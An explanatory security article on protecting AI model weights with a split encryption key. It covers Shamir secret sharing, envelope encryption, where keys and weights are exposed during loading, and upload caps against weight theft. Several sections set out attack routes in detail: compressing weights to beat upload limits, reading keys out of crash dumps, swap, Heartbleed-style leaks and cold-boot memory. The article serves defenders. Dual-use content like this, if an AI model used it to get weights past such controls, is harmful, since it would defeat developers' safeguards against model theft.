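# Reassembling a split encryption key for AI model weights: where the key is exposed and what splitting protects

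## Encrypted weights, their key and its shares

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's consent. A developer can keep the weight file encrypted on disk and in transit between data centres. The developer then has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a file that may be terabytes in size.

A key that small is easy to copy, though, and a single administrator who has it can decrypt the weights alone. Key splitting prevents this. The developer divides the key into n shares and gives each to a different custodian, either a person or a computer system. Any k custodians acting together (a quorum) can recover the key, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The mathematics behind this dates from 1979 and is not in doubt. But to use the key, the custodians normally combine their shares on one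 machine, the combiner, and whoever controls it at that moment has the whole key.

### Envelope encryption

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. Only a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, can easily handle that much data. The usual choice is AES with a 256-bit key in GCM mode, which also produces a short tag that lets the decrypting program detect any change to the file.

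Decrypting the weights takes little time. In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) built an encrypted version of a common weight-file format and timed the loading of one 300 MiB weight matrix. Decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and copying data in memory took most of the rest. At that rate, decrypting two terabytes would take about six minutes.

The key that encrypts the weights is the data key. It now needs protection of its own, and the standard answer is to encrypt it under a second, longer-lived key, the wrapping key. Engineers call the arrangement envelope encryption. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the procedure: a program generates the data key locally, encrypts the data with it, has the wrapping key encrypt ("wrap") the data key, and stores the encrypted data and the wrapped data key. With W for the weights, D for the data key and K for the wrapping key,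 the storage system ends up holding two things:

- the encrypted weights, Enc(D, W)
- the wrapped data key, Enc(K, D)

To load the model, a program has D unwrapped with K and then uses D to decrypt W. The wrapped data key does not need to be secret, because it is useless without K. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers they can safely store it next to the data.

The wrapping key encrypts only the data key, which in turn encrypts the weights, for three reasons. First, Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so encrypting two terabytes of weights directly would take some 30 million requests, each sending part of the model to the service in plaintext (readable form). Second, a developer who wants to change the wrapping key has to re-encrypt only the 32-byte data key, not the two terabytes. Third, one wrapping key can serve many data keys, so the number of keys that need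 the strictest protection stays small.

Some systems use several data keys per weight file. Zhu and colleagues give every weight matrix its own data key and store the wrapped keys in the file's header. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 707 such matrices, this adds about 178 KB. Only the number of data keys changes, so for simplicity the explanations here assume one per weight file.

A developer can encrypt the wrapping key under another key, and that key under another, but AWS notes that the key at the top of the chain must exist in plaintext for anything below it to be decrypted. Shamir made the same point in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), writing that "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it". The top key therefore needs protection other than encryption, such as a physical device, an access rule, or division among several people. Real systems often combine these.

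### Devices and services that hold keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a physical device that stores keys and uses them for cryptographic operations inside its casing. The glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, from the US standards institute NIST, includes resistance to intrusion and visible evidence of tampering in its definitions. A program sends a wrapped data key to the HSM and gets the data key back, while the wrapping key stays inside. An attacker who takes over the server attached to an HSM can request decryptions for as long as the access lasts, but cannot extract the wrapping key.

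A key management service (KMS) puts keys behind a network interface. When a caller asks for a decryption, the service checks the request against the customer's policy and, if the policy allows it, performs and logs the decryption. AWS keeps its customers' wrapping keys in HSMs and offers no way to export them in plaintext. Google sells both HSM-protected and software-protected keys, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, so a key "in a KMS" is not necessarily in an HSM. Data keys do leave a KMS, because the caller needs them. AWS's *Generate data keys* describes a service that returns a new data key in plaintext for immediate use, along with a wrapped copy for storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that, with a KMS, reading the weights depends on being authorized in the policy rather than on knowing the key. Someone who can edit the policy therefore has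 about as much access as someone who holds the key.

Encrypting stored data does not protect it while a program computes with it. A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, is meant to protect data at that stage. It is a program or a whole virtual machine that the processor isolates from everything else on the same computer. The operating system cannot read its memory, and the hardware switches off debugging tools that would let an administrator watch it run. The workload operates on unencrypted data inside the TEE, and results are encrypted again when they leave for main memory, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The Swiss NCSC's *Technologiebetrachtung Confidential Computing* adds that the machine's operator has no access only if the hardware works as promised, so the user has to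 trust the hardware's supplier instead of the operator.

Attestation lets a remote party distinguish an enclave from an ordinary program pretending to be one. The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) includes attestation in its definition of confidential computing, which requires an attested, hardware-based TEE. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that defines the vocabulary, separates the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier that appraises it and the party that relies on the result. One of its use cases is an encrypted machine-learning model on a customer's device. The manufacturer's service appraises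 the device and releases the decryption key if it passes. A key-release policy lists the software and hardware that may receive a key. Attestation identifies the running software but doesn't show whether it will leak the key, so somebody must also have reviewed its code.

### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's paper on dividing a secret among several people opens with an old textbook problem. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, they need at least 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

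Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The person who splits the secret, called the dealer, picks a random polynomial q of degree k − 1 whose constant term, q(0), is the secret. The dealer gives custodian i the value q(i). Any k custodians can combine their points to determine q and calculate q(0).

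Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that after every step one keeps only the remainder on division by 97. The dealer draws two random coefficients, say 15 and 8, and gets

q(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x² (mod 97)

| Custodian (x) | 42 + 15x + 8x² | Share (remainder mod 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 104 | 7 |
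| 3 | 159 | 62 |
| 4 | 230 | 36 |
| 5 | 317 | 26 |

The dealer then destroys the polynomial and the original secret.

Now custodians 1, 2 and 4 meet. They do not need to work out the whole polynomial, since a standard formula, Lagrange interpolation, gives its value at zero as a weighted sum of the shares. The weight for custodian i is the product, over each other custodian j present, of j / (j − i):

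- custodian 1: (2/1) × (4/3) = 8/3
- custodian 2: (1/−1) × (4/2) = −2
- custodian 4: (1/−3) × (2/−2) = 1/3

Fractions have a meaning modulo 97. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 65, because 3 × 65 = 195, which leaves remainder 1. So 1/3 is 65, 8/3 is 8 × 65 = 520, which leaves 35, and −2 is 95. The combiner computes

35 × 65 + 95 × 7 + 65 × 36 = 2275 + 665 + 2340 = 5280 = 54 × 97 + 42

and the remainder is the secret, 42. The weights 35, 95 and 65 depend only on which custodians turned up. They contain nothing secret, and anyone can compute them in advance, a fact that threshold decryption exploits to use a private key without rebuilding it.

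Suppose instead that a thief has shares 1 and 2 and lacks a third. Their two terms in the sum come to 2275 + 665 = 2940, which leaves 30. If y is the missing share of custodian 4, the secret is

30 + 65y (mod 97)

As y runs from 0 to 96, this expression takes every value from 0 to 96 exactly once. If y is 36 the secret is 42, if y is 39 it is 43, and if y is 7 it is 0. For each possible secret, a polynomial passes through the thief's two points. For example, 43 + 62x + 57x² and 0 + 78x + 84x² both give 65 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 2. The dealer drew the coefficients uniformly at random, so all 97 polynomials are equally likely, and the thief cannot learn anything about the secret from the two shares, even with unlimited computing power.

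The remainders are necessary for this. Without them, the first two shares would be 65 and 104, and a thief who knew that the coefficients were non-negative whole numbers could work out that the secret is an even number from 26 to 52, which leaves 14 candidates instead of 97.

For a real 32-byte key, the dealer either uses a prime larger than any possible key or, as Shamir suggested for long secrets, cuts the key into short blocks and shares each one separately with fresh random coefficients. Each share is about as long as the key. A thief with k − 1 shares and a copy of the encrypted weights can still try keys one by one, but the shares do not shorten the search through 2²⁵⁶ possible keys.

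The dealer can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new polynomial with the same constant term. Old and new shares cannot be combined, so a thief who steals two shares before the replacement and one after it cannot recover the secret. Any three old shares still give the secret, though, so they remain dangerous until someone destroys them.

### Two layouts

A developer with an encrypted weight file has a choice of which key to split.

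| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Key that the custodians hold in shares | data key | wrapping key |
| Stored beside the encrypted weights | nothing more | wrapped data key |
| Steps from quorum to readable weights | rebuild the data key, decrypt the weights | rebuild the wrapping key, unwrap the data key, decrypt the weights |
| What one rebuilt key opens | one weight file | every file whose data key it wrapped |

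Layout A has fewer parts. If the developer gives every file its own data key, an attacker who captures that key during reassembly gets only one model. But the custodians need a new set of shares for every new file, so a developer who saves many versions of a model during training would soon leave them with many shares to store. With a file format like that of Zhu and colleagues, layout A would require 707 separate splits for one 32-billion-parameter model.

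Layout B needs only one split for any number of files. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys for other software, uses this pattern and by default splits its "unseal key". Once a quorum has supplied its shares, the rebuilt unseal key decrypts a stored root key, which decrypts the keys that protect the data. The wrapping key can also be the private half of a public–private pair. Anyone with the public half can then wrap a new data key, and the custodians have to meet only for decryption.

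The layouts also differ in whether the rebuilt key has to reach the machine that decrypts the weights. That machine always needs the data key, which is the key the custodians rebuild in layout A. In layout B, they can rebuild the wrapping key elsewhere, such as inside an HSM, and send the machine only the data key the job requires.

Changing custodians takes little computation in Layout B, because the developer only has to generate a new wrapping key, split it and re-wrap the 32-byte data key. This doesn't stop someone who has a copy of the old wrapped data key and can still gather a quorum of the old shares, because the data key itself hasn't changed. To keep that person from reading the stored file, the developer has to encrypt the weights again under a new data key and delete the old copies. Any old copies already outside the developer's control stay readable with the old data key.

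### Who holds the shares

Shamir imagined company executives who each carried a magnetic card. A cheque-signing machine would accept any three cards, build a temporary copy of the signature key and later destroy it. Modern practice is similar, and the custodians are typically operators, security staff or senior managers. According to KodeKloud's training notes, *Unsealing with Key Shards*, Vault defaults to five shares and a threshold of three, with each share going to a different custodian.

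A three-of-five split follows a rule in Shamir's paper, n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of shares and k the number needed to recover the key. If two custodians lose their shares, the other three can still recover the key, and a thief who then steals two of those three shares cannot recover it. Any three custodians can also block recovery by refusing to cooperate, which may be what the developer wants. Custodians can hold different numbers of shares. In Shamir's example, the president gets three values of the polynomial, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that the president can sign alone.

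Cloud providers also use "quorum" for approval rules that don't involve key shares. AWS requires several employees to approve administrative changes to its HSMs, and each operator authenticates their actions with a hardware token. The keys in those HSMs stay whole, and an access rule stops an employee from making changes alone. With Shamir's scheme, a group of fewer than k custodians doesn't have enough information to reconstruct the key, so the protection doesn't depend on a rule that someone could disable.

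A service that restarts servers at three in the morning cannot wait for three managers to find their cards, so it needs automated custodians. These are programs or key services, each of which holds one share and releases it under its own policy. Control of the custodians must be separate in practice. Suppose any three of a wrapping key's five shares can rebuild it, and the shares are in five cloud accounts. An administrator who can log in to three of those accounts can rebuild the key alone.

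## Where the key and the weights are exposed during one model load

In this example, a developer uses layout B and keeps a two-terabyte encrypted weight file in cloud storage, next to its wrapped data key. Five custodians hold shares of the wrapping key, and any three can rebuild it. A server has just restarted and must reload the model onto its accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs and TPUs) that do the model's arithmetic.

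### From stored ciphertext to running model

The server first copies the encrypted file from storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that nobody can read a well-encrypted file without its key, so they allow the developer to keep the file in ordinary cloud storage, at a lower security level than the machines that decrypt it.

Three custodians then send their shares to the combiner over encrypted connections, so the shares are readable only at the two ends. All three shares arrive within seconds if the custodians are programs, but if they are people, the first share may stay in the combiner's memory for an hour until the third person logs in. The combiner then computes the weighted sum of the shares, which gives it the wrapping key almost at once.

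The component that unwraps the data key passes it to the program that loads the model. This program may run on another machine. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a KMS unwraps the data key. The loading program supplies a one-time public key, and the KMS returns the data key encrypted under it, so machines on the route between them can't read the data key.

The loading program decrypts the file and copies the weights to the accelerators. At the speeds Zhu and colleagues measured, one machine would take about 43 minutes to complete the whole load, including the copying in memory.

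| Stage | What is readable | Where | For how long | What a thief has to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at rest | single shares | with each custodian | months or years | three custodians |
| Shares in transit | the shares that have arrived so far | combiner's memory | seconds to hours | the combiner, or three custodians |
| Wrapping key rebuilt | three shares and the wrapping key | combiner's memory | under a second, if the program erases them | the combiner |
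| Data key unwrapped | the data key | combiner, then the loading server | minutes | the combiner or the loading server |
| File decrypted | the weights and the data key | loading server's memory | minutes to an hour | the loading server |
| Model running | the weights | accelerators' memory | days to months | the server or its accelerators |

The durations are estimates for ordinary servers. The "under a second" is optimistic, because ordinary software often leaves copies of a key in memory.

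The weights are exposed longest while the model runs, because accelerators need them unencrypted to multiply them. The keys are no longer needed by then, so the model would keep running even if all five custodians destroyed their shares. A thief who controlled the server could copy the weights without ever seeing a key.

Exposure also grows with the number of servers. If a hundred servers each run a copy of the model, all of them receive the data key and hold readable weights, even if the custodians met only once.

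### One machine instead of three custodians

The central argument against relying on a split key is that during reassembly a thief can steal the key from one machine, the combiner, instead of robbing k custodians. This works if the combiner handles the shares in readable form and the thief can read its memory while it holds k shares or the rebuilt key. The thief then gets the key whatever n and k are.

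The thief can also compute the shares of custodians who did not take part. In the example with the secret 42, custodians 1, 2 and 4 sent 65, 7 and 36. Those three numbers determine the polynomial 42 + 15x + 8x², which gives the shares of custodians 3 and 5. Issuing fresh shares of the same secret afterwards does not help, because the thief already has the secret.

Some assumed figures show how much this matters. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of robbing any given custodian, and the five thefts are independent. The chance of getting at least three shares is

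10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.0000776

or about 0.008%. Now suppose the combiner is better guarded than any custodian, and the yearly chance that a thief captures the key there is 1%. That is roughly 130 times the risk from the custodians.

Splitting the key still helps. If one person held the whole key, the total risk would be about 3%, made up of the 2% risk from that person and the 1% risk from the machine where the key is used. The three-of-five split lowers the total to 1.008%. Moving to five of nine lowers it only to 1.000%, because nearly all the remaining risk is in the combiner. The developer would have to cut the combiner's risk to about 1 in 13,000 per year to match the custodians' risk under the three-of-five split.

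Neither the 2% nor the 1% comes from measurement, and independence is the most doubtful assumption of all. Custodians in one company tend to use the same login system, the same model of laptop and the same cloud provider. Suppose some fraction of each custodian's 2% comes from events that expose all five shares at once, such as a break-in at the shared login system:

| Part of each custodian's 2% that hits all five at once | Yearly chance that a thief gets three shares |
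|---|---|
| none | 0.008% |
| one twentieth | 0.11% |
| half | 1.0% |
| all | 2% |

Even a small risk shared among the custodians makes the split about fourteen times weaker. When half the risk is shared, the custodians are as weak as the combiner, and when all of it is shared, five custodians protect the key no better than one. Hardening the combiner then leaves the custodians' shared weakness in place. If the custodians' login system also controls the combiner, a single break-in there gives an attacker both routes to the key.

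The combiner holds the key for less than a second, but a thief who controls the machine can wait for the next reassembly. The short exposure therefore gives little protection if the custodians rebuild the key whenever a server restarts, and more if they rarely rebuild it. Suppose the thief goes unnoticed for 30 days and reassemblies happen at random times. The chance that at least one falls within those 30 days is about 15% with two reassemblies a year and about 99% with one a week.

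For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer keep the key service offline by default and connect it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. Requiring a quorum of people to meet has a similar effect, since nobody can decrypt anything between meetings.

Engineers can also avoid exposing the key during reassembly by running the combiner inside an HSM or an enclave. Or they can eliminate the combiner with threshold decryption, in which each custodian computes with its own share and no machine ever receives k shares.

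### What one captured key opens

Under layout B, a thief who takes the rebuilt wrapping key can open the existing files and any that the developer encrypts later, until someone changes the key.

Layout A limits the loss to one file but requires more reassemblies, and each one gives the thief a chance to capture a key. Suppose a developer loads 200 encrypted files once each, and every reassembly has a 0.01% chance of capture.

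| | Reassemblies | Chance of at least one capture | Files that one capture opens | Expected number of files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout A | 200 | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Layout B, wrapping key rebuilt for every load | 200 | 2% | 200 | 4 |
| Layout B, wrapping key rebuilt once and then kept in an HSM | 1 | 0.01% | 200 | 0.02 |

Rebuilding the wrapping key for every load is clearly the worst choice, with an expected loss 200 times that of the others. Layout A and the HSM arrangement have the same expected loss. Under layout A, the developer has a 2% chance of losing a file and will almost certainly lose no more than one. With the HSM, a loss is much less likely but would include every file. A developer with one model that would be catastrophic to lose and 199 old ones of little value should probably care more about how often that model's key is exposed than about the expected loss.

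The calculation assumes that each capture is independent of the others. A thief who keeps access to the combiner collects every key the custodians rebuild there, so under layout A the thief eventually has the key to every file the developer loads during that time. Files that nobody loads, which might include hundreds of training snapshots or a retired model, stay safe. Under layout B, the first reassembly exposes those files too.

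If the loading server and the combiner are separate machines, an attacker who captures only the loading server does the same damage under either layout. The server receives only the data key for the model it is loading, and it will soon hold that model's weights in readable form anyway.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A thief inside a data centre still has to get the stolen data out. If the network limits outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second, sending a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, while sending a 32-byte key would take about a quarter of a millisecond. The key can also be written on paper as 64 hexadecimal characters.

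Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a cap on uploads might protect weights even from a thief who has completely taken over the servers that run the model. Weights are very large, unlike most things that defenders try to keep secret, such as emails or source code. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it. An upload cap can't protect a key, which is only 32 bytes, because any cap that lets through one sentence of the model's output would let the key through too.

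Anthropic introduced preliminary traffic limits of this kind in 2025 as part of ASL-3, the stricter set of protections it adopted for Claude Opus 4. It expected to lower the permitted rate over time until it would be very hard to steal the weights before somebody noticed, and it wrote that weights might eventually have to be kept on networks with no outside connection. The limits are still in use. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists them among ten controls on weight theft, alongside a requirement that a second person approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so an outsider cannot tell how tight the traffic limits are.

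The most detailed public requirement is in a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes protections meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the think tank RAND defined for model weights. The draft requires every system that needs direct access to the weights to be inside a "Weight Enclave", which is an isolated network within one building and is unrelated to a processor's enclave.

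Control SC-7(10) in the draft requires hardware that physically caps the traffic leaving a Weight Enclave. The cap is supposed to hold even if nobody detects the theft and every other mechanism fails. Thiergart and colleagues give no number, leaving organizations to set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. An appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. Transfers too large for the limit must go on encrypted physical media.

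As the draft states openly, the control assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. This seems reasonable for internal research, and the draft suggests ways to shrink the outputs further, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. The assumption is less safe for a public service. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 English words a second, enough for about 400 simultaneous conversations at 50 words a second each. A service with millions of users needs a far higher limit, which shortens the 93 days in proportion. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the outgoing text so that the same service fits under a tighter limit.

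Attackers could also compress the weights to steal them faster. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss, which would cut the 93 days to between one and six. They demonstrated the sixteenfold figure on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the higher figures for large models are extrapolations. Still, a developer who sets a limit by dividing the file size by the number of days it wants a theft to take should allow for a much smaller file.

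Encryption helps here because encrypted data does not compress, so a thief who has the key and wants to take the encrypted file out past the limit has to move the full terabyte. This only works if the encrypted file is behind the limit. If it is in ordinary cloud storage, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow, a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours and would then need only the 32-byte key from inside the limit.

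So a stolen key is of little use without the ciphertext, but how much protection this gives depends on where the ciphertext is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists technical rules that prevent anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. The ciphertext is more exposed on the encrypted disks that couriers carry between buildings under the SL5 draft. Anyone who steals a disk has the whole ciphertext, and the key is then the only protection left.

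The key and the weights can also sit behind one login. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds the KMS key that protects them, and edits the policy to let themselves decrypt. Splitting the wrapping key blocks this route if the shares are kept outside that account, because the thief can't get a share by editing a policy. But if the combiner runs in the same account, the thief can replace its program with one that keeps a copy of the key, then wait for the custodians to meet.

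### Casa's case against key splitting

Companies that look after cryptocurrency face a similar choice, since anyone with the private key to a customer's coins can spend them. Casa's *Shamir's Secret Sharing*, a page in its security documentation, explains why the company tested key splitting and then rejected it. The first reason is that the whole key exists on one device when it is created, and again each time the customer rebuilds it to sign a transaction. A thief who takes the key on either occasion can steal the funds.

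Casa also objects that if one share leaks, the customer has to replace all of them, which slows recovery from an attack. Its other objection is that nobody can tell from a rebuilt key which shares were used, since every quorum produces the same key. A combiner can log who sent shares, but a thief who controls the combiner also controls that log.

Casa uses multisig instead. The customer has several complete keys on separate devices. Each device signs the transaction with its own key, so the keys are never brought together, and the transaction is valid only with enough signatures. The customer can replace a lost key without changing the others, and the blockchain records which keys signed.

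All three objections apply to a developer who loads weights with a split key, and the first matters more the more often servers restart. But the developer cannot simply adopt Casa's remedy, multisig, which works because the computers that maintain the blockchain count the signatures before they accept a payment. Nothing comparable checks approvals for an encrypted file, so anyone with the key and a copy of the file can decrypt it on their own computer. A KMS can count approvals before it decrypts, but then the key is kept whole and protected by an access rule instead of by splitting.

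A thief who steals a signing key needs nothing else to spend the coins from anywhere, because the record of the coins is public, whereas a thief who steals a data key also needs the ciphertext. However, a customer who suspects a theft in time can make the old signing key worthless by moving the coins to a new one, but a developer cannot do the same for weights that a thief has already copied, whether or not the copy is encrypted.

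Signing also exposes much less than decryption. A signature is meant to be public, so once Casa's customers stop rebuilding their keys, no secret has to leave the device that holds it. If a developer stops rebuilding the wrapping key, the combiner is no longer worth attacking, but the loading server still receives a data key and the accelerators still hold the weights.

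## Reassembling the key on an ordinary server

The simplest combiner is a program on a general-purpose server, usually running Linux. Vault works this way by default. Copies of the shares and the key often stay in memory long after reassembly, and several ordinary operating system functions write memory to disk.

### How many copies one reassembly makes

A share usually arrives as text in an encrypted message. The program decrypts the message into a buffer, extracts the share as text, converts it to bytes and then converts the bytes to a large integer for the modular arithmetic. That makes four copies of each share, or twelve for three custodians. The wrapping key then exists as an integer, as 32 bytes and in the longer form that the AES code needs. Unwrapping the data key adds that key and its own longer form. An ordinary implementation therefore leaves about 17 secret values in memory.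 Erasing only the keys doesn't help much, because anyone who finds one copy of each share can rebuild the wrapping key.

AES works in rounds and needs a different 16-byte key for each. For a 256-bit key, it computes 15 of these round keys, 240 bytes in all, and the first 32 bytes are the original key. Programs normally compute the round keys once and keep them in memory while they use the key.

Compilers and programming languages create copies of data that the programmer didn't ask for. Compiled code saves values from the processor's registers to the stack, the memory for a function's temporary data, where they stay after the function ends until something overwrites them. When a program enlarges a buffer, the old bytes may stay behind at the old address. Java's garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, also moves objects that are still in use and can leave the old copies in place.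 A Java program can't change a string after creating it, so it has no normal way to erase a share received as a string.

### How copies leave memory

The operating system stops one ordinary user's programs from reading another's memory. On Linux, the administrator account, root, can still read any process's memory through a special file or by attaching a debugger. Monitoring agents and backup programs often run as root, so a thief who takes over one of them can do the same.

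When a server runs short of memory, Linux moves some of the data in memory to a swap area on disk. Hibernation writes the contents of memory to disk before the machine powers down. Either copy can include the key and remain long after the combiner has finished, and the disk may later be backed up or sent to a repair firm.

If a program crashes, the system can save the program's memory to a file called a crash dump so that engineers can find the fault. If the kernel (the core of the operating system) crashes, the dump can include all of the machine's memory.

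If the combiner runs in a virtual machine, the host computer can also expose the key by saving a snapshot of the virtual machine's entire memory, and software inside it can't prevent this. Moving a running virtual machine between hosts sends the same data over the network. The hosts' administrators therefore have to be as trustworthy as the combiner's.

Hardware devices can also read memory without going through the processor. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) lists transfers over PCI, FireWire and PC Card connections among the known ways to copy a running computer's memory. Modern servers have a unit, the IOMMU, that confines each device to its assigned memory if the operator has turned the IOMMU on.

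A remote attacker can sometimes make a program send out its own memory. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a bug made public in April 2014 in OpenSSL, the library that many web servers use for encrypted connections. A client could send a short "heartbeat" message and state its length, and the server returned the message. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the real one, so a client that sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes got back its byte followed by nearly 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory. The client could do this repeatedly without leaving a trace in ordinary server logs. The internet company Cloudflare put a vulnerable test server online and challenged the public to steal its private key, and people succeeded the same day.

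A combiner with this kind of bug could leak the key even if the server never reassembles it during the attack. If old buffers still hold shares, an attacker can collect them at different times.

### Microsoft's signing key

In July 2023, Microsoft disclosed that a China-based group it calls Storm-0558 had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to forge tokens that give access to email accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) traced the theft to a crash dump.

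According to that account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a dump of its memory. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, left it in. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. A scanner that looks for leaked credentials missed the key. Later, the attackers took over an engineer's account that had access to the debugging environment. Microsoft called this the most probable way the key was stolen, but it no longer had the logs that would have shown the theft.

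In March 2024, Microsoft corrected its account, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment and that the attackers reached it through the engineer's account. It also revised its description of the race condition, saying it had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft withdrew its suggestion that moving dumps out was standard practice, though it had been permitted. The company now prohibits it.

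The case doesn't prove that a crash dump leaked the key, although people still often cite it that way. It is better evidence for keeping logs. Microsoft required background checks, dedicated accounts and hardware login tokens for its production network, yet it could not establish how the key got out. A developer who runs a combiner should keep records of every dump and snapshot for years, because a theft may come to light long after the reassembly.

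### Reading memory after the power is off

Memory chips store each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes it many times a second. When the power goes off, the data fades gradually, and an attacker with physical access can read it before it is gone. Halderman and colleagues called this a cold boot attack.

The simplest of their three versions of the attack restarts the computer into a small program, 9 kilobytes in one case, that copies memory to another machine. Copying took about 30 seconds per gigabyte. If the operating system wipes memory at shutdown, the attacker briefly cuts the power instead, so the wipe never runs. If the machine clears its memory when it starts, the attacker cools the memory modules with an upside-down can of duster spray and moves them to a computer that doesn't.

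The attacker then has gigabytes of data with a key somewhere in it. Halderman and colleagues searched for the key's expanded form, because fixed rules relate its words to one another. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe against RAM attacks* (2025) shows one such relation, using disk keys that the firmware company deliberately published from its own test. The key is eight four-byte words, the second of which is 496a02f6. The next two words of the expanded form are e3cff4a3 and aaa5f655. XOR, which compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, turns 496a02f6 and e3cff4a3 into aaa5f655. In the expanded form of a 256-bit key, each of the 52 added words is computed from earlier words, most of them by this simple rule. Random data would pass the whole test about once in 2¹⁶⁶⁴ tries, so a program can run the test starting at every byte of memory and report each place where the words fit.

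An attacker can also use the expanded form of the key to correct decayed bits. If a tenth of the ones in a 256-bit key have decayed to zeros, trying the possible corrections one by one takes more than 2⁵⁶ attempts. Using the expanded form, Halderman and colleagues could rebuild nearly any 128-bit key in a few seconds when 10% of its bits had decayed. They recovered keys from several disk-encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker, Apple's FileVault and TrueCrypt. Their automated attack on BitLocker took about 25 minutes on a laptop with 2 GB of memory.

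Keeping the expanded form of the key out of memory may delay a thief by only a few hours. Halderman and colleagues note that a thief can also try the bytes at every position in memory as a key and check whether they decrypt something known. The wrapped data key, which the developer stores openly next to the weights, can serve as the test. If keys start at multiples of four bytes, 64 GB of undamaged memory contains about 17 billion candidates. Trying them all at a million per second takes less than five hours.

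Memory has changed since 2008. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues measured DDR3 and DDR4 modules, the two generations then in use, in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017). 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) covers twelve DDR4 and DDR5 modules.

| | Memory | Temperature | What happened without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halderman and colleagues, 2008 | six PCs built 1999–2007 | 25–44 °C | complete loss after 2.5 to 35 seconds |
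| Halderman and colleagues, 2008 | four of those PCs | about −50 °C | typically under 1% lost after 10 minutes |
| Yitbarek and colleagues, 2017 | five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules | normal operation | a significant part lost within 3 seconds |
| Yitbarek and colleagues, 2017 | the same modules | about −25 °C | 90–99% kept during a 5-second move |
| 3mdeb, 2025 | twelve DDR4 and DDR5 modules | about 18 °C | eleven lost nearly everything within 7 seconds, one took 2 minutes |

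The exception in the last row was a 4 GB DDR4 module, in which only 5.8% of the bits had changed after 20 seconds. Halderman and colleagues could still repair AES keys at that error rate. An 8 GB module from the same product line lost its data almost at once, so the generation of memory does not reliably predict how a particular module behaves. 3mdeb ran each series once and did not cool the modules, so its figures are a lower bound on what a prepared attacker could recover.

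Newer processors also scramble data before writing it to memory. Intel's do this by XORing the data with pseudo-random numbers, mainly for electrical reasons. Yitbarek and colleagues showed that the scrambling in Intel's 2015 processors doesn't stop the attack. XORing a block of zeros with a scrambling key produces the key itself, and memory contains plenty of zeros. They recovered all 4,096 scrambling keys from less than 16 MB of data and then found the AES keys. Searching 8 GB took an eight-core machine about 21 hours. Properly encrypting all memory does stop the attack, because the attacker gets only ciphertext. They noted that Intel and AMD had started to build this encryption into their processors. An operator should check that it is on.

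Servers usually have error-correcting (ECC) memory, which the firmware overwrites at startup. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports that this overwriting prevented usable measurements on an ECC server. It blocks the versions of the attack that restart the same machine, but doesn't help if someone moves the memory modules to a computer that skips this step.

How much a thief gets from a combiner depends on when the combiner loses power. If it loses power while waiting for the third custodian, the thief gets two shares and needs only one more. After a suspicious power cut, a new set of shares should therefore be issued and the old ones destroyed.

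### Defences, and what each one stops

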